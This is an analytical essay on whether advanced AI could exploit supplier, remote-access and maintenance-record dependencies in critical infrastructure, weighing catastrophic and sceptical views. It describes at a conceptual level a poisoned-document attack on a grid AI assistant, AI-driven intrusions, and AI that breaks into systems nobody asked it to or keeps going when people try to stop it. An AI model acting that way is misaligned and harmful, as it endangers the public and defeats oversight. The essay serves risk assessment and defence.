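# Could a highly capable AI exploit hidden dependencies in critical infrastructure through suppliers and maintenance data?

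## What the scenario says and the terms needed to judge it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, communications and health care. The United States counts 16 such sectors, according to *What are dependencies and why should I care?*, a primer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These sectors rely on one another and on outside firms that supply, monitor and repair their equipment. The question is whether a highly capable AI, directed by people or acting on its own, could identify which of these dependencies are fragile and then use suppliers, maintenance connections and technical records to cause wide disruption.

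In an invented example, one maintenance contractor looks after the pumps of sixty small water utilities. Each utility knows its own equipment and very little about the others'. The contractor's files cover all of them, including which towns keep a spare pump motor, which would have to wait months for one, and which have no second source of water. The contractor uses these files to schedule work, but someone who wanted to cut off water could use them to find where one breakdown would last longest. A patient human analyst could do this too. The worry is that an AI could read the files quickly, combine them with those of other suppliers, and help someone act on the result before the utilities had noticed their own weak points.

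The case is invented, but the outsourcing it describes is common. An official of the US Environmental Protection Agency told the trade outlet MeriTalk that most American water systems are small and rural, lack in-house technical expertise, and usually have a third party manage their computers.

### Equipment, connections and records

A water utility uses information technology (IT) for email, billing and documents, and operational technology (OT) to monitor and control physical equipment. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the main difference is that the logic running in OT directly affects the physical world. OT engineers put safety first, then keeping the process correct and running, and rank secrecy lower. They also keep equipment in service for a long time, so an OT network often contains machines designed without the internet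 in mind.

The typical OT device is the industrial controller, or PLC (programmable logic controller), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, motors or switches. A controller at a water tower might read the water level and start a pump when it drops. Many sites can also run in manual mode, with staff doing the controller's work by hand, which matters when the computers fail.

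OT networks were once isolated, but most now have at least one remote-management path, meaning any connection through which an operator, supplier or contractor can monitor, update or control equipment from elsewhere. This definition is deliberately broad. *Configuring and Managing Remote Access for Industrial Control Systems* (2010), published by Britain's CPNI and the US DHS, includes even private lines leased from a telephone company, because the operator cannot check the security of a line that someone else owns. It lists eleven roles that may need remote access, including vendors, system integrators, field technicians, regulators and customers.

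Operators have practical reasons to give suppliers remote access. CPNI and DHS describe on-site support as the old norm and an expensive one, in time and materials. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, notes that remote access helps where water and sewer systems cover a large area, and that the same utilities are short of staff. Old equipment adds to the need for specialists, since once a manufacturer stops supporting a product, the operator must keep rare skills in-house or hire them. The trade magazine Control Design describes machine builders who collect operating data from their customers' machines and use it to flag the maintenance that a warranty calls for and to plan site visits. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also lists real-time analysis and predictive maintenance as benefits.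 Cutting the connections would bring back the costs and delays that operators adopted them to avoid, and some small utilities would not have enough staff to manage without them.

Suppliers also hold maintenance data, which covers work orders, fault histories, asset lists, drawings, configuration files and service schedules. In separate guidance on operational technology records, NCSC (2025) and agencies from six other countries sort an operator's information into five groups: design information, business information such as supplier contracts and service areas, identity and access data, operational readings, and risk assessments. They warn that a collection of this information can give an attacker a capability that no single document would. They also note that an attacker with deep knowledge of a system can target parts that are hard to replace, which prolongs the disruption.

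*Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), estimates that such engineering configuration data is unlikely to change in five years and may last for twenty or more. A stolen drawing of a pumping station can therefore stay useful for years, whereas stolen office passwords lose their value once staff change them. The centre also tells operators to ask whether vendors, service technicians and consultants hold copies, which an operator may not know offhand.

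### Four kinds of dependency

A dependency is one system's need for another, as when a water works needs electricity. If the power station also needs water, the two are interdependent. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, by Lewis and Petit, treats an interdependency as two dependencies that an analyst has to study separately. It also distinguishes direct from indirect dependencies. A household depends directly on electricity, and indirectly on whatever the electricity company needs, including telephone lines and fuel deliveries. Indirect dependencies are more likely to stay hidden, because the household has no contract with the fuel supplier and no reason to know its name.

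The standard classification comes from Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly, in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). It has four classes, and CISA gives an everyday example of each:

- Physical: one system needs the material output of another. A water plant needs chemicals and electricity from outside producers.
- Cyber: one system needs information from another. A fuel terminal needs its accounting and billing computers before it can distribute fuel.
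- Geographic: several systems share a location, so one event can hit them all. Gas, electric and water lines may run along the same strip of land.
- Logical: the link runs through human decisions, markets or rules. New regulations for the chemical industry affect every sector that uses chemicals.

The logical class is the vaguest and least studied. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, criticize analysts for treating it as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely including it in their assessments. The contractor with sixty customers creates dependencies of this kind. No pipe or cable joins those utilities, which may be hundreds of miles apart. But if pumps fail at two of them in the same week, the contractor decides which to repair first, and the second town's water depends on that decision. A map of pipes and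 cables would miss this link, but the contractor's service schedule and customer contracts might reveal it.

Most dependencies do no harm because there is slack somewhere, such as a second supplier, a full tank or a generator. A brittle interdependency has little slack and no good substitute, so a small failure in one place causes a large one elsewhere. Brittleness can be temporary. For example, a town with two working pumps loses its slack while one is away for repair.

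### Cascades and common causes

Failures can reach many places in two ways, and the scenario could involve either. The first is a cascade, in which one failure causes others, within a network or across several. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes one from February 2021, when a winter storm in Texas disrupted natural gas production. Gas-fired power stations failed next, then the wider power system, and with it water distribution and the petrochemical industry. People died, and no single operator was responsible for the whole chain.

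In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once because they share a supplier, component, update or setting. If a contractor sent the same faulty update to all sixty utilities, sixty towns could lose water on the same morning even though no failure spread from one town to another.

Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, draw the same distinction and point out that a common cause can also set off cascades. They also describe escalating failures, in which one failure makes an independent one worse or slower to repair. Their example is the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada, in which failed monitoring software kept operators from containing a power line fault before it spread. In the scenario, an attack on a repair firm could therefore do harm without breaking any equipment, if it came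 while the firm's customers were already dealing with a failure.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. Mathematical models of spreading failure apply to cascades. A finding that most disturbances die out locally would be a reason to worry less about cascades, but much less reason to worry less about a shared supplier, where the number of victims depends mainly on how many customers the supplier can reach and how similar their equipment is.

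### The scenario as five conditions

For the scenario to come true, five things have to happen:

1. The AI identifies a fragile dependency, one whose failure would hurt many people or last a long time.
2. The AI, or the person it is helping, gains access to the equipment or to a firm that serves it.
3. That access produces a physical or service effect: a pump stops, or a hospital can no longer admit patients.
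4. The effect spreads beyond the first target, by a cascade or through a common cause.
5. Defenders fail to prevent the damage or to repair it in time.

All five conditions have to hold, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of five chances, each assuming that the earlier conditions have held. If each chance were one half, for illustration, the attempt would succeed one time in 32, or about 3 percent. This is a fair reason to doubt the scenario, but attackers can try again. Thirty independent attempts at the same odds would give about a 61 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who catches the first will usually close the gap it used, and an attacker who fails also learns something. AI's effect on the overall chance of success depends on which of the five chances it changes, by how much, and whether it also makes attempts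 easy enough to repeat.

The first condition is necessary for this scenario but not for wide disruption in general. Nobody planned the Texas failures, and a careless attacker could hit a brittle dependency without looking for it. Even if AI turned out to be poor at finding hidden dependencies, accidental or indiscriminate damage would remain possible, and AI might still make it more frequent by helping attackers gain access.

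*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's science agency CSIRO, divides the risk that advanced AI brings to critical infrastructure in a similar way: new capabilities, ways in, spread between systems, control, and capacity to respond. It notes that these are not stages in a fixed order. The same is true of the list above, since an intruder may get in first and look for the fragile part afterwards. *SoK* has a broader scope because it includes the AI tools that operators install for themselves. In one of its examples, someone tampers with the documents that a grid company's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. In the present scenario, such tampering matters only as one possible way in. *SoK* also has no separate step for turning access into a physical effect. That step should be separate because an intruder can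 be inside a network for months without knowing how to damage the process it controls.

### Three versions that need different evidence

The phrase "AI attacks infrastructure" covers three different situations.

In the mildest version of the scenario, a human attacker uses AI as an assistant to read manuals, write code or draft deceptive emails. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more the attacker can achieve with AI than without it. The best evidence compares similar people with and without the tool. Results for one group do not carry over to another, because a novice may gain a great deal from advice that a state intelligence service has had for twenty years, while the service may gain mostly speed.

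AI can also carry out most of an attack while people choose the target and give the order. Evidence for this has to show that AI systems can complete long chains of steps without human help at the hard points. Some of it comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where researchers test attack or defence skills, and some from investigations of real intrusions. In both, it matters how much the humans still did, because a case where an expert had to step in at every difficult moment counts as assistance.

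The last possibility is that an AI acts without being told to. This includes a system that has an ordinary task, or permission to attack one target, and breaks into something else because that helps it finish. Judging this version takes evidence about behaviour as well as ability: whether systems start intrusions that nobody requested, how often, under what conditions, and whether they carry on when people try to stop them. A criminal's success with an AI tool shows only what the tool can do on command. Equally, good behaviour in an AI left to itself would be little protection against a criminal who has found a way to direct it. Thapa and colleagues name criminals, insiders, activists and state-backed groups as adversaries, so their scheme applies mainly to the two versions with a human in charge.

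### A scale of severity

How bad an outage is depends on how many people lose a service, for how long, and whether anything can stand in for it. Money is a poorer guide. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, puts the damage from the NotPetya malware at more than $10 billion and notes that it stopped the shipping company Maersk for a week. That is an enormous bill, but it was largely a commercial loss. Where exactly to draw the lines is a matter of judgement, and these are workable:

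| Level | Who loses service | For how long | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local disruption | Customers of one operator, or one town or district | Hours to days | Spares, manual operation, help from neighbours |
| National emergency | Several regions, or a whole country in one essential service | Days to weeks | Central government, through rationing, emergency powers or aid from abroad |
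| Catastrophe | Much of a large country, or several countries, in several essential services at once | Weeks to months | Nothing adequate; people die in large numbers because repair falls behind need |

Most of the commonly cited cyber incidents belong near the top of the table. BlueDot Impact lists a ransomware attack that made a German hospital turn away emergency patients, which was a local disruption, though a grave one for those patients. The ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to shut its fuel lines falls between the first two levels. The 2021 Texas storm, which was not an attack, came closer to a national emergency than either. None of these was a catastrophe as the table defines it.

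Local disruptions that happen at the same time can do more harm than the same disruptions would separately. One town without water can manage with a borrowed pump and a visiting crew. If sixty towns lose water in the same week, their neighbours have no pumps to lend, and the crews all work for the same contractor, which can't help every town at once.

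## The case that advanced AI makes supplier-based attacks a catastrophic risk

Attackers have rarely managed to disrupt infrastructure widely, and people who expect AI to change this attribute much of the past safety to a shortage of skills and labour. Deliberately breaking equipment takes knowledge of computer networks and of how a turbine or pumping station behaves, and few people have both. It also takes long hours studying the drawings, contracts and fault logs that describe the target. On this view, AI would supply the missing knowledge and do the reading, so the shortage would no longer protect infrastructure.

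BlueDot Impact argues that attackers spend most of their effort studying the target and turning a known weakness into a working attack, and that for infrastructure both tasks require understanding the physical process. Even states have needed a long time to prepare. Triton, malware aimed at industrial safety systems, took two years, according to BlueDot. For Russia's thirty-minute attack on the Ukrainian grid, it gives more than six months in one passage and a year and a half in another. Slow preparation gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder, so an attacker who prepares faster is also less likely to be discovered.

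The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper from October 2023, made a milder version of this case. It predicted that AI would keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers and improve their targeting, because future systems would process more information at once. It listed energy, transport, health care and finance as already frequent targets. It also judged that the models of the day gave attackers limited help, since their answers were often wrong or useless, and it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The forecast about barriers has held up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, underground markets now sell ready-made AI attack tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs.

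### From scarce experts to many targets

The argument that these attacks could become catastrophic depends on four AI abilities, the first of which is breadth of knowledge. Someone planning to disrupt sixty water utilities would once have had to recruit a hacker, a pump engineer and a person who understands supply contracts. A general AI model has learned from the writings of all three trades, so one person can question it about each. But it is unlikely to have seen the drawings and settings of a particular pumping station in training, because these are seldom public. Supplier records could fill that gap, which is why maintenance data matters so much to this version of the argument. Thapa and colleagues accept only part of it. They find that AI reduces the effort of moving from office networks to industrial ones, but that an attacker still needs to understand the process and engineering of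 the site.

AI could also help attackers work through long, tedious documents. Dubber and Lazar (2025) write in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that language models can quickly extract, translate and summarise material that used to take analysts days. They cite confirmation from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units use such models to process stolen mailboxes and outline networks. A twenty-year fault log is probably no harder to read than a mailbox, but it is harder to know which of its ten thousand entries matter, and the confirmed cases do not show that AI can do this.

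AI can also work on many targets in parallel. Suppose a specialist needs six weeks to learn one site well enough to disrupt it. A hundred sites would take that person more than eleven years, while a hundred equally able AI agents could finish in six weeks. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. A mistake that exposed one agent could therefore expose the rest.

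The remaining ability is to find combinations of weaknesses that no single operator can see. Two towns might each plan to borrow water from the other in an emergency while both rely on the same spare motor in the same contractor's warehouse. Neither town's files would show the problem, but comparing their accounts in the contractor's files would. Sixty utilities form 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible groups of three, which a machine could check but nobody would check by hand. This is the most distinctive part of the argument, but it has the least evidence, since its supporters infer the ability from AI's skill at reading and do not demonstrate it.

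### What a very large attack might look like

*Business Blackout* (2015), published by the London insurance market Lloyd's with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack on the US power grid, and later work on catastrophic grid attacks builds on it. A hostile group hires programmers who know the electricity industry. They spend months studying its markets, networks and control systems while a second team watches for signs of discovery and power engineers advise on how much damage would be enough. In July, their malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, cutting power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington DC. Water pumps, ports, electric trains and card payments stop. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks.

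Lloyd's calculated the losses for three variants:

| Variant | Generators damaged | Time until 90% of supply returns | Sales that businesses lose directly | Lost US output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | $60.9 billion | $243 billion |
| Slower recovery | 50 | 3 weeks | $130.2 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion |

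The first two variants have the same number of damaged generators, yet one more week without full supply more than doubles the loss. Much of this follows from the Cambridge team's economic assumptions that, for as long as the outage lasts, exports from the blacked-out areas stop entirely and consumption and labour productivity there fall by half. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and offered it as a stress test for insurers, not a prediction. On the severity scale set out earlier, the standard variant is a national emergency, and only the extreme one comes near a catastrophe.

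The scenario predates today's language models, so people carry out the whole attack. Anyone worried about AI can ask which of the hired programmers, lookouts and engineers a model could now replace. Suppliers also matter. The attackers look for staff whose routine work takes them to several power plants. A few power companies notice unusual traffic, but they take it for a fault or a vendor's diagnostic connection and do not tell one another.

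### Two routes to $100 billion of damage

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. An attacker could try to cause an outage on this scale by damaging equipment that takes months to replace, or by starting a cascading blackout and then keeping it going.

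Causing a long blackout through physical damage alone looks harder than the Lloyd's figures suggest. Fifty generators make up roughly a tenth of the region's capacity. Grids hold some capacity in reserve, and most undamaged plants can restart within about a day, so losing a tenth should not by itself leave half the customers without power for weeks. An attacker might have to wreck several hundred generators to do it that way. On the hottest days, though, some regions have little or no reserve left.

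The indirect route would prolong a blackout by making operators afraid to reconnect. In the Lloyd's scenario, the outage is long partly because utilities are reluctant to reconnect before they know what destroyed the generators. Colonial Pipeline was similarly cautious in 2021, when it kept its fuel lines shut for about six days although the ransomware had reached only its business computers. A second blackout, just as supply was returning, would make operators more cautious still. This route requires less damage to equipment, but the case for it rests on a guess about how people would behave. A government with tens of millions of citizens without power might well order utilities to reconnect and accept the risk.

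GovAI finds that attackers on either route are limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, not by any single technical bottleneck. It concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions, partly because an AI that could enable low-skilled people to carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. Someone who holds the catastrophic view can accept the finding but reach the opposite conclusion, because coordination takes labour that AI agents can supply. A shared supplier would also reduce the coordination needed, since one break-in could open many similar sites.

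### Weapons that continue without orders

Dubber and Lazar focus more on states that build fully autonomous cyber weapons than on cheap help for criminals. They give two reasons why governments would aim such weapons at electricity, fuel and water. Governments could use the threat of civilian harm to coerce other states, and a weapon that retaliates by itself would deter enemies even if they had cut off the country's leaders. This deterrent would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear forces. If a state lost control of such a weapon, it might be very hard to stop, because software can copy itself and keep running, whereas a rogue drone runs out of fuel or ammunition.

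None of this requires an AI cleverer than people in every respect. Dubber and Lazar find existing AI tools for every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access and does it. They think the remaining problem is combining the tools reliably, and in 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a weapon that combines them. Their worked example ends with wiped election records, so it does not address how an attacker would get from access to physical damage. They define a catastrophic risk as one with low or unknown probability and enormous losses, so a case for taking such a risk seriously can succeed without showing that the event is likely.

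### How one false record could spread

An attacker might falsify maintenance records as well as read them, as Thapa and colleagues show in their review. Their example is the grid company's AI assistant described earlier, which a vendor supplies to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. It consults manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor notices. Someone corrupts one of these sources before it reaches the company. During a difficult shift, the assistant gives switching advice that is unsafe but looks consistent with normal procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Even if no component breaks at this point, the action puts more stress on neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same false information and makes the cause harder to find.

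The review uses the example to explain its five dimensions of risk. The last column gives the number of sources behind each dimension, out of 226 that the reviewers kept after screening. Some sources count more than once.

| Dimension | What happens in the grid example | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | An attacker uses AI to tailor the false information | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | The information enters through a document, update or vendor channel | 65 |
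| Cross-system propagation | Other tools and neighbouring systems act on it | 23 |
| Control authority | An operator under time pressure trusts the advice | 40 |
| Response capacity | Vendor and operator are unsure who is responsible for the repair | 35 |

The spread of failures between systems matters most for catastrophic risk, because it can turn a failure at one company into a failure across a region. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI adds links that older maps of pipes, cables and contracts leave out. Several operators may use the same model or the same vendor's document store, so a single fault in it can cause failures at all of them. Automated decisions can also spread an error faster than staff can check it, whereas many physical failures take hours to spread, which leaves time to respond. Protective AI tools may also react to one another and amplify a disturbance they are meant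 to dampen.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the review synthesizes existing literature and does not measure any attacks. It describes the empirical evidence on propagation as sparse and cautions that its source counts reflect how much has been published, not how often events occur. Seven times as many sources deal with new capabilities as with propagation. A reader of this literature could easily get a strong impression of what AI can do to one system but find little evidence about how the effects would spread to the next.

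### Official and industry statements

Governments, research institutes and AI companies have moved towards seeing the risk as catastrophic, though most stop short of that view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI can help attackers strike critical infrastructure faster, on a larger scale and with more sophistication. It adds that up to its publication in February 2026, AI had mainly sped up or scaled up familiar kinds of attack. Kauffman's *CISA executive warns OT sector* reports that Nick Andersen, the head of cybersecurity at CISA, told the industrial sector that AI lowers the cost of attacking and lets attackers scale up in ways defenders are not used to, but that the basics of defence still apply.

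The research institute RAND has published several studies on the subject. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) tell policymakers to expect AI-enabled attacks and strengthen infrastructure, though they say the exact capabilities and timing are unknown. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that failures of advanced AI could widely disrupt essential services even without an attacker.

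Testimony in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the cyber abilities of current models as "credible risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure". It attributes part of the danger to rivals who copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its outputs, and says that recent progress follows a long trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, disagrees and sees a jump in automated attacks with Anthropic's Mythos model. The disagreement matters for how much warning defenders can expect. But IAPS thinks such attacks will opportunistically exploit poor security, which differs from patiently searching for hidden dependencies.

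### Which of the five conditions have evidence behind them

The claim that AI can help attackers gain access has the strongest support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a November 2025 case in which an AI developer said attackers had used its models for 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. This is evidence about breaking into computer networks in general, and it does not show that attackers could reach a pump's controls through a supplier's connection.

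There is also some evidence that defence would be slow. IAPS notes that many systems go without security fixes for months or years, and that developers of industrial software may lack the money or the access to AI models to find their own flaws. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise run four times with about fifty participants, a third of them current or former US officials. In the scenario, uncontrolled AI agents attacked vehicles, water and power, and many participants thought that existing capabilities could not cope. Participants also did not know which infrastructure most needed protection and fell back on the government's general list of sectors. The exercise assumed the AI's abilities, so it is evidence only about the defenders.

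The case for catastrophic risk mostly assumes that AI can find fragile dependencies. Confirmed uses of AI involve stolen mail and network outlines, and it is an inference that AI could also find a weakness spread across several firms. The Ukrainian blackouts prove that a cyberattack can cut off electricity, but skilled state teams carried them out after long preparation. The case also assumes that AI could give a weaker attacker the same control over a physical process.

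The claim that failures would spread has the least evidence. Thapa and colleagues propose mechanisms but don't measure them, and Lloyd's included a regional blackout in its scenario because it wanted an extreme event to test insurers against.

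## The case that AI speeds up familiar attacks without making catastrophe likely

Many people who study attacks on infrastructure agree that AI helps attackers but doubt that it makes a catastrophe much more likely. Their reasons fall into two related views. On the amplification view, AI helps attackers get in faster, but they still rely on weak passwords and equipment that operators have left open to the internet, so ordinary security remains the right defense. On the engineering-knowledge view, an intruder still needs knowledge of a particular plant to wreck it, and operators have protections that nobody can switch off over a network. A person can accept either view and reject the other.

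### Faster attacks on the same weaknesses

The industrial security company Dragos sets out the amplification view in *AI in the Breach*, published after it helped to investigate an AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility. Dragos had not seen any real attacker use AI to take over and disrupt infrastructure autonomously. It judged that current models offer no new ways to attack industrial equipment, but that they reduce the time and skill an attacker needs to find that equipment from inside an office network. A password stopped the attempt to reach the Mexican utility's control systems. WaterISAC, the US water sector's security information centre, reached a similar judgement in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It found that such attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that they make common weaknesses quicker to exploit.

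*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), an August Axios article, quotes security specialists who agree, although they spoke during a wave of attacks on American water systems. One recalled that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. AI shortens that work, but the weakness already existed. The attacks had caused limited disruption by then, with changed water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices in some towns. In November, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quoted former CISA official Doc McConnell, who said AI lets attackers increase the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks".

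If this view is right, operators already know most of what to do. A long, unusual password stops an attacker who guesses quickly as well as one who guesses slowly, and neither can reach a controller that has no outside connection.

Incident counts up to 2025 give the view some support. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 publicly reported cyberattacks with physical consequences, including halted production, in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The security commentator Dale Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, describes the number as very small and largely unchanged since 2022. AI chatbots spread around the world in those years, so the count should have risen if they had been turning many would-be attackers into successful ones.

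However, the count covers only public cases, and most of the fall came from ransomware, which dropped from 45 incidents to 23. Attacks by political activists rose from one to eleven. That would fit the idea that AI helps amateurs most, but Peterson warns against reading trends into such small numbers. The figures also predate the much stronger models of 2026. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), from the Russian security company's industrial team, reports that victims confirmed more attacks meant to cause physical damage.

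Dragos also has a commercial interest. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) describes a product Dragos released in June. Security vendors usually profit from alarm, so Dragos is somewhat more credible when it plays down autonomous attacks. But it also tells operators that prevention alone is no longer enough and that they need to monitor their industrial networks, a service it sells. Like any investigator, it knows only about intrusions that somebody noticed.

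A more serious difficulty is that a large enough increase in speed can make more targets worth attacking. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that there might be only twelve of a given industrial system in the world. In the past, few attackers would have spent weeks on something so rare. Wieczorek says the work now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model, though defenders can use the same models to build protection for those twelve systems. Speed also lets attackers use a familiar method against many targets at once. If sixty utilities share a contractor and a weak password, the same attack could reach all of them in a night. The view that AI amplifies familiar attacks is therefore a good guide to how attackers will get in, but it doesn't show how much harm they could do.

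### Breaking a plant takes more than breaking in

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that a lack of engineering knowledge holds attackers back: "Wanting to destroy a plant is common. Knowing how takes years in an industry". Sending a command to an industrial controller has long been easy. The hard part is knowing which command will do lasting damage, which takes expertise in refrigeration or hydraulics rather than computing. The article contrasts an intruder who understood refrigeration and destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food plant with the makers of malware for water plants, whose program deleted itself because of a coding error. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), on which the article draws, calls many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

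In the example of the pump contractor, an intruder who reaches a pump's controls can turn it off, but an operator can turn it back on. To cut off a town's water for a month, the intruder would have to know how to ruin the motor, whether a protective device would stop the pump first, and whether the town keeps a spare. These details differ between sites, so an intruder targeting sixty towns might have to work them out separately for each one.

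Even an intruder with perfect knowledge would meet safeguards that do not depend on the network. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the intruder sends. Staff can also run many plants by hand, as they did for about 16 hours at a North Dakota waterworks in March 2026, and full tanks give them time to make repairs. Ciaran Martin (2025), a professor at Oxford, writes in *Does digital security equilibrium hold under AI* that when flight systems failed, planes in the air landed safely with backup communications and manual flying, and that trains should stop when their signals fail. He concludes that hackers can easily cause mayhem in most sectors but not mass casualties, with health care as the glaring exception.

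Engineers can build in more of these limits. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, proposes identifying the functions that must not fail and making their worst failures impossible to cause digitally. This would limit the damage from even a brilliant attack. Steffenson also doubts that ordinary network defence can keep pace with AI, and so supports the engineering-knowledge view but disagrees with the amplification view.

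The part of the argument that relies on scarce knowledge is getting weaker. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios in an industrial test laboratory. Human attackers are learning too. Dragos has watched several groups study how plants control their processes and how to disrupt them, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Kaspersky ICS CERT itself expects AI to soon make up for what today's clumsy attackers lack.

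The safeguards do not weaken as attackers learn, but not every site has them. Ginter and colleagues describe an attack on the Russian system that tracks animal products, in which some meat plants switched to paper certificates while others were so fully automated that they had to stop work for days. Safeguards also tend to protect people and machines by shutting things down. A train that stops at a dead signal avoids a crash but doesn't make its delivery. On the severity scale used here, a catastrophe consists mainly of losing essential services for weeks. A relief valve does little about that, so spare parts, reserve capacity and practice in manual operation are more useful.

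### Five conditions and fifty attempts

Sceptics can also point out that an attack succeeds only if all five of the scenario's conditions hold. If each has a 50 percent chance, as in the earlier calculation, an attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If each has an 80 percent chance, it succeeds about 33 percent of the time, so even someone who thinks every step is likely should expect the attempt to fail. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

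The forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this kind of model conjunctive and notes that the total probability can never exceed that of any single condition. If an attacker had a 1 percent chance of turning access into physical damage, the total would be 1 percent even if AI made the other four conditions certain. Evidence that AI is good at breaking into networks therefore does little by itself to establish the catastrophic case.

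The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, distrusts such calculations. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump six hurdles on the way to the Republican nomination, put each at 50 percent and arrived at a chance of about 2 percent. Trump won it. Yudkowsky names three mistakes that push these products too low, and each could occur here:

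- People forget to update. An attacker who has already found the key contractor and entered its network is probably skilled, so the remaining conditions are likelier than they would be for an average attacker.
- People overlook other routes, such as hitting a fragile dependency by accident.
- People shy away from high numbers. If they call a 95 percent step 70 percent, five such steps give 17 percent where the right answer is 77.

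Some commenters on the post defended the method, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament used it all the time. Multiplying the chances is valid if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, but the guesses at those chances can be wrong.

Believers in the catastrophic case can also reply that attackers will keep trying, especially if AI lowers the cost of each attempt. Fifty independent attempts at 3 percent each would give about a 78 percent chance of at least one success, but the result depends heavily on how the attempts are linked:

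| Assumption about the 50 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, at 3 percent each | 78% |
| Defenders learn, so each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 26% |
| All use one method, which works everywhere or nowhere | 3% |

Attackers also learn, which pushes the numbers back up. The last row is less comforting than it looks because an average of 1.5 of the fifty attempts still succeed, as in the first row, but they all succeed or fail together. The first row describes separate incidents, perhaps two neighbouring towns without water one year and a port the next. The last describes a small chance of fifty successes at once, which is the pattern of a common-cause failure. Independent attempts make some success likely but not a large one, since an attempt that meets all five conditions may still cause only a local disruption. The risk of catastrophe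 therefore depends more on the links between attempts than on their number.

### Thirty years without a catastrophe

*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 commentary by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, relies on the historical record. People had predicted a catastrophic cyberattack since the mid-1990s, and none had come. Every year for more than a decade, forecasters had also said that non-state groups would have the necessary skills within two or three years. Lewis attributes the alarm partly to memories of nuclear fear and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and partly to a wish to scare people into action. The record of predictions without a catastrophe now covers about thirty years.

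Comparisons with wars and natural disasters also suggest that a cyberattack on infrastructure is unlikely to be catastrophic. An interview in War on the Rocks puts the combined losses from four recent large cyber events at $8 billion to $10 billion and argues that natural disasters remain far more destructive. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* draws on military history and disaster research to argue that scenarios of catastrophic cyberattack are unrealistic. Lewis recalls that planners before the Second World War expected bombing to break civilian morale and production, but resistance hardened and factories recovered. A Cato Institute chapter predicts that a major attack on American infrastructure would cause serious but not catastrophic damage, though it warns that a hasty overreaction could add considerably to the harm.

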